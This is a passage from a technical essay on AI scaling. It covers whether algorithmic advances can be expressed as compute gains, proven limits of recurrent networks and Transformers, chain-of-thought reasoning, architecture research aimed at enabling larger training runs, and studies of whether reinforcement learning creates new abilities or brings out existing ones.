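Uncertainty about the yearly rate also makes forecasts of whether AI could speed up its own development less certain. Cunningham and colleagues asked under what conditions better AI would make AI research accelerate, even with human staff and training compute held constant. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both tripled each year, and that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises a model's ECI by about 15 points. Under these assumptions, the acceleration would sustain itself if each additional ECI point made research at least 15% more productive.

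Cunningham and colleagues put the actual productivity gain at no more than about 9% per ECI point. Models gave no clear gain in early 2025. The best models had improved by 16 points by the time Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from one, and a factor of four over 16 points compounds to 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the engineers' estimate too high but expect the effect of each point to grow.

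The threshold is very sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% inferred from the engineers' reports. But if much of the past progress came from larger training runs, research had less effect than assumed and the threshold would be higher. After weighing both corrections, Ho considers a self-sustaining acceleration less likely than before but does not rule it out.

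Scale-dependence also affects proposals to limit AI development. One proposed treaty would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its authors also want to restrict research on algorithms, because they expect the compute needed for a given ability to fall threefold each year. Forethought argues that if most improvements need larger runs, such a cap would stay effective for longer and the research restrictions would be less necessary. A plan that lets compute grow but tries to hold back algorithms would probably fail, because at large scale even a clumsy version of a much better method outperforms the old one. The rapid catching up that Scher measured weakens the case for relying on a cap alone. Developers under the cap could still use distillation to copy abilities from any larger models trained before it took effect.

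## Can a new algorithm make possible what more compute alone would not?

Researchers can express any improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, provided that the old method would reach the same result with enough compute. If it never would, the gain has no finite value. Suppose that two methods have these (invented) loss curves, where C is compute relative to a small run:

old method: loss = 2.2 + 0.8 × C^(−0.2)

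new method: loss = 2.0 + 0.8 × C^(−0.2)

| Loss to reach | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.25 | 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, old method | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 1,048,576 | never |
| Compute, new method | 4.2 | 32 | 135 | 336 | 1,024 |
| Compute-equivalent gain | 7.6 | 32 | 243 | 3,125 | none |

Comparing the methods only at a loss of 2.6 would show a gain of about eight but would not show that the old method's loss stops falling at 2.2. Larger experiments only partly solve this problem, because Lourie and colleagues found that small runs give poor estimates of where a curve flattens. A mathematical proof about what a design can compute is firmer evidence of a limit, and such proofs exist for both recurrent networks and Transformers.

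### Copying a text with a fixed-size memory

A recurrent network keeps only a fixed-size memory, called its state, as it reads a text. Mamba and related designs do too, although they can be trained in parallel. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) asked whether such a network can read a random string and then write it out.

Once the network has read the string, its output depends only on its state. If two different strings leave it in the same state, it writes the same thing for both and gets at least one wrong. It can therefore copy at most as many strings as it has states. A memory of b bits has 2^b states, and a vocabulary of D tokens allows D^L strings of length L, so

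share of strings copied correctly ≤ 2^b / D^L

A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits to store. A memory of one million bits therefore holds about 64,000 of them, and each token beyond that divides the chance of a perfect copy by 50,000. The proof relies on no unproved conjecture and holds for any number of parameters and any amount of time per update, so adding compute to either would not raise the limit of about 64,000 tokens.

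A Transformer stores something for every token it reads, so its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a Transformer with only two layers that copies text by lookup. It takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same sequence in the original, and writes the token that follows it there. Induction heads work similarly. The method can go wrong if a sequence occurs twice, but in a random string of 64,000 tokens, the chance that any four-token sequence repeats is less than one in a billion.

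The theorem rules out a single fixed-memory network that copies strings of every length, but for any particular document, some fixed-memory network is large enough to copy it. Developers can enlarge the network's state, as they usually do in larger models, and ordinary text needs less memory than random text because it takes fewer bits per token.

In experiments, fixed-memory networks did worse than the theorem requires, struggling to copy strings that would fit in their memory. Jelassi and colleagues trained networks to copy strings of up to 300 random letters, which take about 1,400 bits. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has 32,000 bits, more than enough. Yet Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the Transformers, and an LSTM didn't learn the task at all. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba and the LSTM failed on strings only slightly longer. A Transformer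 with a position encoding designed for copying handled 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

The difference also appeared in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues gave models a list of names and telephone numbers and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a Pythia Transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Both had trained on the Pile, and Mamba models generally had slightly lower loss than Pythia models of the same size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that Mamba and Transformers with equal loss did about equally well on common benchmarks, but this similarity evidently doesn't extend to finding exact details in a long input. Loss is an average over all tokens, and few tokens in ordinary text depend on such details.

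Fixed memory is no handicap when the network receives the search key before the text rather than after it, because it can ignore everything that doesn't match. In another test that used this order, Mamba and the LSTM handled inputs much longer than those in training and beat several of the Transformers.

### What a Transformer can work out in one pass

A Transformer can carry out only a limited number of steps one after another. Suppose someone rearranges a row of five cups many times. A person can follow the rearrangements one by one, but a Transformer that has to answer at once receives the full list of them together and passes the information through its layers only once. It could combine the rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, but a list of 1,000 would still need about ten rounds. For any fixed number of layers, some lists are too long for this method.

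Researchers compare Transformers to circuits of simple logic gates to prove that no cleverer method would work. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through. One pass through a Transformer corresponds to a circuit whose depth stays constant as the input gets longer, and whose number of gates grows only polynomially. The circuit may include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The class of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰. Another class, NC¹, includes all of TC⁰. Its circuits can have a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate has at most two inputs. Most experts believe that NC¹ also contains problems outside TC⁰, but this has not been proved.

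Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied this to school mathematics in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. They showed that evaluating an arithmetic expression with brackets and solving a system of linear equations are each at least as hard as the hardest problems in NC¹. If the conjecture is true, no Transformer with a fixed number of layers can give the answers directly for inputs of every length, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the length.

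The result depends on how precisely the network stores numbers. Feng and colleagues let the number of bits grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, which gives about 20 bits for a million tokens, close to what real models use. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes a fixed number of bits, which confines direct answers to AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. Computer scientists have proved that tracking rearrangements of five objects lies outside AC⁰, so under this stricter assumption the limit on the cup problem doesn't depend on the conjecture.

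Even under these theorems, the compute-equivalent gain is finite for inputs of a given length, because a wide enough network could in principle store the answer to every question. But a list of only 20 moves, each chosen from 60 rearrangements, allows about 4 × 10³⁵ questions, and no developer could ever supply the compute such a network would need.

Adding layers is a far more efficient way to extend what a Transformer can do in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough to track a changing state, as in the cup problem, and to decide whether a path connects two points in a network. Going from 1,000 tokens to a million therefore only doubles the required depth. So more compute can overcome the limit for inputs of practical length if developers use it to add layers, but not if they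 use it only for width or longer training.

### How written steps raise the limit

Writing intermediate steps lets a model do more sequential computation without more layers, because each token it writes becomes input for another pass through the network. In the cup problem, the model can write down the new order after every move, so each line depends only on the previous line and one move.

Feng and colleagues proved that a Transformer with five layers, and a width that doesn't depend on the length of the problem, can evaluate arithmetic expressions of any length by writing out intermediate steps. A recurrent network of constant size can't, even if it writes the same steps. The steps help only if the model can look back at them, which requires the growing memory that also makes copying possible.

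In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much different numbers of steps add:

| Number of steps for an input of n tokens | For n = 1,000 | What a Transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | only problems in TC⁰ |
| proportional to log n | about 10 | at most what a computer with about log n bits of working memory can solve |
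| proportional to n | about 1,000 | among other things, every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve |
| polynomial in n | for n², 1,000,000 | exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the usual normalisation. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with fixed precision. They found that T steps are enough to solve any problem that a circuit with about T gates can solve, while a logarithmic number of steps solves nothing outside AC⁰.

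All these results concern what a network could compute with some setting of its parameters, not whether training finds that setting. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared theory and training on a version of the cup problem that uses 60 rearrangements of five objects. Small Transformers that had learned to write the running result solved every test, up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about what guessing among 60 answers gives. Models that wrote a result only every second move or less often also did no better than guessing. Without any written steps, networks with two layers could follow about 8 moves, four layers about 30, and eight layers about 110.

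Large general-purpose models did much worse. He and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on the same problem written in words. Without a chain of thought, no model got more than 3% right, even when the problem had only four moves. The theorems don't explain this failure, because small networks trained for the task could follow many more moves in one pass. The Qwen3 models also failed on a version equivalent to counting steps around a 60-hour clock, which a fixed-depth Transformer can solve at any length.

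Even with a chain of thought, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 62% of problems with four moves and 29% with eight, and no model exceeded 7.5% beyond eight moves. In theory, writing out the steps makes the problem solvable at any length, but these models made mistakes or ran out of space.

### Chain of thought and model size

Chain-of-thought prompting came before most of this theory. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked solutions in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out, and left the model's parameters unchanged. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the effect depended strongly on the model's size:

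| Model | Answers only in the examples | Reasoning in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The best earlier result was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on such problems, with a second model choosing among its answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues put the threshold for benefiting at around 100 billion parameters, although the 62-billion-parameter PaLM already improved. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, which made their answers worse.

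Written reasoning gave a compute-equivalent gain of less than 1 for the smallest models and more than about 9 for the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model. With it, that model beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model answering directly, though the larger model had used roughly nine times as much training compute. So only large models benefited from this algorithmic advance. The theory doesn't predict the threshold, since a five-layer Transformer with the right parameters can solve long expressions step by step. The small models of 2022 presumably had the capacity to reason in written steps but hadn't learned to do it reliably.

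Later training made chains of thought useful in far smaller models. In one study, He and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and three smaller models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, that the Chinese company DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by its larger R1 model. They let each model finish its reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with filler. This lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of contest problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points. The smallest model has about a sixtieth of the parameters at which Wei, Wang and colleagues had placed the threshold.

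Compute fell much less than that ratio suggests, because developers now train small models on far more text. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would use about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, over 40% of what GPT-3 used. The two experiments also measure different things. Wei, Wang and colleagues compared two prompts for a model trained for neither, while He and colleagues removed the reasoning from models trained to rely on it. Those models might do better without it if developers trained them to answer directly, so the 52 to 60 points may overstate how much the problems require written steps.

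He and colleagues changed the reasoning in other ways and found that the final answer mostly repeats something the model has already written. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing all of it. When they kept only the first half of the Qwen3 model's reasoning on a set of contest problems, the model answered 33% correctly, and the right answer already appeared in 38% of those halves.

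### Making larger training runs possible

Much research on network design has a more practical aim than making more problems solvable. Millidge (2026), in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*, argues that the main purpose of this work is to remove whatever stops developers from training larger models, and that lowering the loss at a fixed size is secondary. Patel and Han share this view.

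Residual connections are a good example. In a plain stack, each layer transforms the previous layer's output. If every layer shrinks the signal by 10%, less than 0.003% remains after 100 layers, and if every layer enlarges it by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold. The corrections sent back through the network during training shrink or grow in the same way, so the early layers learn almost nothing or training breaks down. A residual connection adds each layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input, which keeps the signal usable through many more layers. Before developers adopted this design around 2015, using more compute to add layers soon stopped helping. Millidge notes that the problem returns in a milder form in very deep networks, where the accumulated signal grows and later layers have less influence.

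Normalisation can prevent training instability that barely affects small models. Attention compares tokens by multiplying two lists of numbers element by element and adding up the products, then applies an exponential function to the result. In larger models these sums vary more, and the exponential magnifies the differences until training becomes unstable. Rescaling the lists before comparing them prevents this. According to Millidge, the rescaling makes little difference to the loss of small models but is vital for stable training at large scale. A small experiment would therefore measure a compute-equivalent gain of about 1, even if a large run failed without the rescaling.

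The same difficulty affects the comparison of optimisers. In Gundlach and colleagues' tiny network, AdamW saved only a modest amount of compute over simple gradient descent. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), Millidge lists simple gradient descent, even with momentum (which carries over part of each update to the next), among the optimisers that fail to keep lowering the loss. Both claims could be true, since we can't tell from the tiny network what happens in one a hundred thousand times larger.

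Other advances save memory instead of arithmetic. A simple implementation of attention stores a score for every pair of tokens. For 100,000 tokens, that means 10 billion scores, or 20 gigabytes at two bytes each, for every attention head. FlashAttention, which Patel and Han mention, computes the scores in blocks and never stores them all at once. It produces the same result with about the same number of operations or slightly more, so its compute-equivalent gain in FLOP is about 1, but it makes training on long texts practical.

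Memory also limits a trained model when it generates text. For each new token, a Transformer reads the keys and values, which are numbers it stores for every earlier token. A hypothetical model with 80 layers and 64 heads per layer, where each key and value consists of 128 two-byte numbers, stores 2.6 megabytes per token, or 262 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. If groups of eight heads share their keys and values, the total falls to 33 gigabytes. Millidge credits such sharing with raising the practical input length from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands. Developers also replace some attention layers with fixed-memory layers, but Millidge doubts that these can replace attention completely, for the reason that Jelassi and colleagues proved.

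Mixture-of-experts designs let developers enlarge a model without proportionally increasing the computation per token. Millidge puts the largest models without this design at hundreds of billions of parameters and the largest with it at about 10 trillion.

The evidence for this view is mostly practical experience. Millidge says much of *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* is an attempt to put tacit knowledge into words, and neither essay reports an experiment that removes one of these inventions from a very large training run. Such a run would be expensive and would probably fail. Millidge also describes most barriers as inefficiencies that start small and compound with scale, rather than as absolute limits. If so, the compute-equivalent gain keeps growing, as in the table at the start, until no one can afford to use the old method.

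Millidge argues that loss falls smoothly with compute only once the objective, data, architecture, optimiser and computing infrastructure are all good enough not to limit it. Published scaling laws therefore come mostly from designs that already scale well. A forecast based on them estimates what more compute would achieve with those designs, but gives little evidence of what it would have achieved without the research that produced them.

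### Tools and scaffolding

Developers can also improve a model after its initial training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to do this and divides them into five types. Developers can give the model tools such as a web browser, write it a better prompt, generate several solutions and select one, or have a model generate data for further training. The fifth type is scaffolding, a program that organises the model's work, for example by splitting a task into parts and passing results between them.

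To compare the methods, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more training compute would have brought the same improvement. Most methods matched the effect of increasing compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. When a method required fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They relied on published results rather than their own experiments, and different methods helped with different tasks, so multiplying the gains together would not give a valid total.

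Those estimates describe the models of 2023. A rough later figure comes from GPT-4o and o3, whose ECI scores differ by 22 points despite similar pretraining loss. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 15 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, that gap equals about a 29-fold increase. Lorica attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning, and o3 also uses more computation on each answer, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of tools or scaffolding.

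For some tasks, no such conversion is possible. A model with a web browser can report yesterday's election result, but a model that finished training last month could not have learned it with any amount of training compute. A tool can also remove a theoretical limit on what a network can do by itself. The copying theorem assumes that the network reads the string once and then has only its memory. If a program lets the same network return to the text, the network only needs to remember its place, which takes a few dozen bits even for a text of billions of tokens.

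## Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring out existing ones?

Raschka describes post-training as only giving a model access to what it learned in pretraining. If so, the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Kaplan says reinforcement learning teaches skills, in which case more of it could add abilities the model did not get from pretraining. Researchers have tested this mainly by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and comparing which problems they can solve.

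### Learning from answers that a program can check

Most of this research concerns reinforcement learning with "verifiable rewards". The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program checks each one by comparing the final number with a known solution or by running tests on a piece of code. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

In a widely used version called GRPO, the update makes an answer more or less likely depending on how it did relative to the others in its group:

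weight = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Rare successes get more weight than common ones. But if all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method can therefore only reinforce what the model already does some of the time.

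### How a rare success can look like a missing ability

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 0.01), pass@1 is 1%, pass@16 is 15% and pass@256 is 92%. Someone who gave it one attempt per problem might conclude that it can't solve such problems, but with 256 attempts they might conclude that it nearly always can.

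On a benchmark, researchers average pass@k over many problems, and a model that is better at one attempt may be worse at many. In this invented example, training makes a model much more reliable on problem A but stops it from ever solving problem B:

| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: A (p = 0.10) | 10% | 81% | 100% |
| Before training: B (p = 0.01) | 1% | 15% | 92% |
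| Before training: average | 6% | 48% | 96% |
| After training: A (p = 0.90) | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| After training: B (p = 0) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After training: average | 45% | 50% | 50% |

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They took Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, and compared them with versions that others had trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. They also tested models for programming and for problems with pictures. The versions trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

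They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it on 821 competition problems that were not in its training set:

| | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 450 steps, the model solved about 43 fewer problems within 256 attempts than before training, but after 150 steps it solved only about 7 fewer. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three of the trained models did slightly better than the base model at 256 attempts, and all six did on MATH-500, an easier test. So the evidence that training narrows the range of solvable problems is weaker than the evidence that it didn't widen the range much.

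The trained models also solved mostly the same problems as their base models. On AIME 2024, a contest with 30 questions, the 7-billion-parameter base model could solve 23 and a trained version could solve 19, all among those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the model it started from solved 19 of those. For two contest questions, Yue and colleagues calculated how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found them about as likely as the base model's own more probable answers.

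By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek's much stronger R1, meaning it was fine-tuned on solutions R1 had written, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts Yue and colleagues tested. They conclude that a stronger teacher can supply new ways of reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning of the kind they studied mostly makes a model use its existing ones more reliably. They suggest that the base model keeps the search for answers during reinforcement learning too narrow, because answers far from what it would normally write are usually nonsense and earn no reward.

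### Did the base models only guess?

A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and it has more chances to do so when it makes many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given question right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained using DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. The base model caught up when only the answer had to be right, but when the reasoning also counted, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing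 because the contest took place after the base model's training data ended. There was little difference on MATH-500 and another contest set, since the base model could solve those problems with correct reasoning within a few attempts, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues used another language model, with 8 billion parameters, to judge the reasoning, because checking so many solutions by hand would have taken too long. They ran it several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases themselves, but it could still have made systematic mistakes.

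Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the models' solutions to the hardest problems they had solved. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of its 25 problems on GSM8K and 5 of its 6 on AIME 2024. But they used a smaller model than Wen and colleagues did, and six contest questions are too few to settle the matter. The base models also caught up in programming, where the results are harder to attribute to luck because a program that passes all its tests is rarely a guess. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the result in mathematics, but not the whole pattern.

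Wen and colleagues also proved that rewarding right answers tends to promote sound reasoning, provided that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts, and that sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10%. About 69% of the rewarded answers then contain sound reasoning, so rewarding them makes sound reasoning more common. The theorem explains how training can improve reasoning without anyone checking it. But it describes how training strengthens something the model already does, so it doesn't show that training creates a new way to reason. In Wen and colleagues' training run, sound solutions to AIME 2024 became noticeably more common within the first 20 steps. Such a quick gain is easier to explain if the base model already had most of the ability.

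### Problems that the base model never solved

Longer or more varied training might produce abilities that short runs don't. The best-known evidence comes from ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and found solution strategies beyond those of the base model. The gains included letter puzzles that the base model had done poorly on. Wen and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues also reported a loss in pass@k. ProRL's mixture of tasks could matter as much as the length of training, since Yue and colleagues' longer runs on mathematics alone made pass@256 worse.

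Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a small programming language, which no model could have seen in training. They based it on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of problems, the program had to accept tapes that contained a certain sequence of colours. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems and solved none. Even an average success rate of 0.03% would probably have produced a few successes in 12,800 attempts.

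Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. With partial credit alone, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 0.01%, but a few attempts began to succeed. From there, they rewarded only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

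This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model from almost never solving a kind of problem to solving it reliably, though the training needed the right help. On a harder family of *Manufactoria* problems, partial credit slightly raised the number of passed tests but never led to a fully correct program. Training on simpler problems first could replace partial credit, but only if they involved a similar skill. Practice at matching colour patterns worked, while equally difficult practice at reading the colours as binary numbers didn't.

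Sun and colleagues tested how far such learning carries over with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on six separate features, such as gravity or a moving container, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features in ways it had not trained on, up from almost none. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that required a different kind of insight, such as finding a starting position from which the ball repeats its path perfectly.

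### Learning to combine skills

Combining known skills is a plausible way for reinforcement learning to produce something new. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing repeated letters. The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so the model had to remember what each one did. Yuan and colleagues then continued training in different ways and tested the models on combinations of functions that this second stage had not used:

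| Second stage of training | Two functions combined | Three functions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The last model also solved about 15% of four-function problems, although it had never trained on more than two at once. Practising single functions didn't teach the model to combine them, and neither did copying correct solutions.

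With more attempts, the trained model's lead shrank on easy problems, as Yue and colleagues had found, but grew on hard ones. For combinations of five functions it grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues regard this as clear evidence of a new skill. The growing lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula for pass@k produces the same pattern whenever training makes a very rare success somewhat less rare. In this invented example, training only multiplies the success rate by ten:

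| | 1 attempt | 1,024 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (p = 0.0001) | 0.01% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| After training (p = 0.001) | 0.1% | 64% | over 99.9% |

The lead grows from almost nothing to 54 points and then disappears. Whether it seems to grow or shrink depends on how hard the problems are and where the experimenter stops.

Yuan and colleagues' other results are more persuasive. Before the second stage, the model ignored the combination in more than half of its failures on three-function problems. Afterwards this mistake disappeared, and most failures were slips in applying a single function. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After training on combined string functions, it solved 35%, with no further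 practice at Countdown. The string training didn't help a model that hadn't learned the basics.

Other studies also indicate that the training problems must require combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Models with 4 to 30 billion parameters trained on these pairs did much better on chains of three problems than models trained on single problems. Accuracy was 69% rather than 40% for the 4-billion-parameter model, and 80% rather than 70% for the 14-billion-parameter model. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills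 often fails to improve performance on combined tasks.

Some combinations of skills are easier to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, followed a model as it learned Countdown and drew each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. The model learned trees that split the work evenly before it learned long, lopsided ones. It also solved puzzles whose trees had shapes that did not appear in training.

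### What pretraining has to supply

Yuan and colleagues' Llama model had already been trained on a vast amount of text, probably including programs in which one function acts on the result of another. Reinforcement learning might therefore have brought out a general ability to combine functions instead of creating it. To rule this out, researchers have to control what the model learned beforehand.

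*Select and Improve* (2026) did this with chains of small algebra problems. The researchers first fine-tuned models on examples, then applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five problems. When the examples included some chains of two, the models learned to solve the longer ones. When the examples covered only single problems, the models didn't improve, even though they had every skill they needed. The researchers acknowledge that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. This may be because Yuan and colleagues' training included combinations of only two functions, which the model sometimes got right from the start, while a model that has never chained problems would almost never complete a chain of three.

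*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models could transfer their reasoning to an unfamiliar setting only if pretraining had included at least a little material from that setting. Results on the hardest unfamiliar tasks were 10.8% better when part of the compute went to mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, than when all of it went to reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites similar work in which a model stopped improving under reinforcement learning, but kept improving when it was first given extra pretraining on text rich in certain reasoning habits.

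A small amount of the right experience can be enough for further training to take a model well beyond what it has seen. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, researchers pretrained a Transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew exactly what it had seen. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved, even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on correct solutions helped at first, but the gains soon levelled off.

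The most detailed study of this kind uses chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games between human players. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and applied reinforcement learning on puzzles with one best move at each step. Because a chess position has a limited number of legal moves, they could check how likely each model was to play the right one before and after reinforcement learning.

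On easy puzzles, training mostly made the models more likely to play right moves they already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of right moves the models had almost never played, but it also reinforced wrong ones. This mixture helps explain why, across whole benchmarks, success in one attempt kept rising while success within 16 attempts stayed nearly flat for all but the smallest of the four model sizes compared. A nearly flat average can therefore hide gains on some problems and losses on others.

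### Do the gains scale predictably?

Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on this question. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the average success rate on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The success rate R followed an S-shaped curve as the compute C spent on reinforcement learning grew:

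R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets the steepness. A change in the training method can raise the ceiling, or it can only help the model approach the same ceiling faster. An invented example shows why the difference matters. Both methods start at 20% and have B = 1, but one has a ceiling of 50% and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the other a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 3,000:

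| GPU-hours | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method, lower ceiling | 35% | 44% | 48% | 50% |
| Slow method, higher ceiling | 30% | 43% | 54% | 58% |

A developer who compared them only in short runs would choose the wrong one.

In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, allowing longer chains of thought slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, which fits the theory that written steps extend what a Transformer can compute. Larger batches of problems had a similar effect. Calculating the model's output probabilities more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because the chips that generate the answers and the chips that update the model otherwise compute slightly different probabilities for each token. Letting the model keep writing new answers during updates made training faster but hardly changed the ceiling. Different ways of scaling the rewards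 also had little effect on it.

These categories are not fixed. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one method and then undid them one at a time, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. With the other choices in place, even the more precise calculation made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. The ceiling also varied by about 0.02 between repeated runs of the same method, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

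The forecasts were accurate for stable methods. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted the result at 100,000. That forecast covered only a doubling of compute, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming results from models with a thousandth of its compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found forecasts reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in programming and planning. In that range, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted about as well as the S-curve, so most runs are too short to show where the ceiling is.

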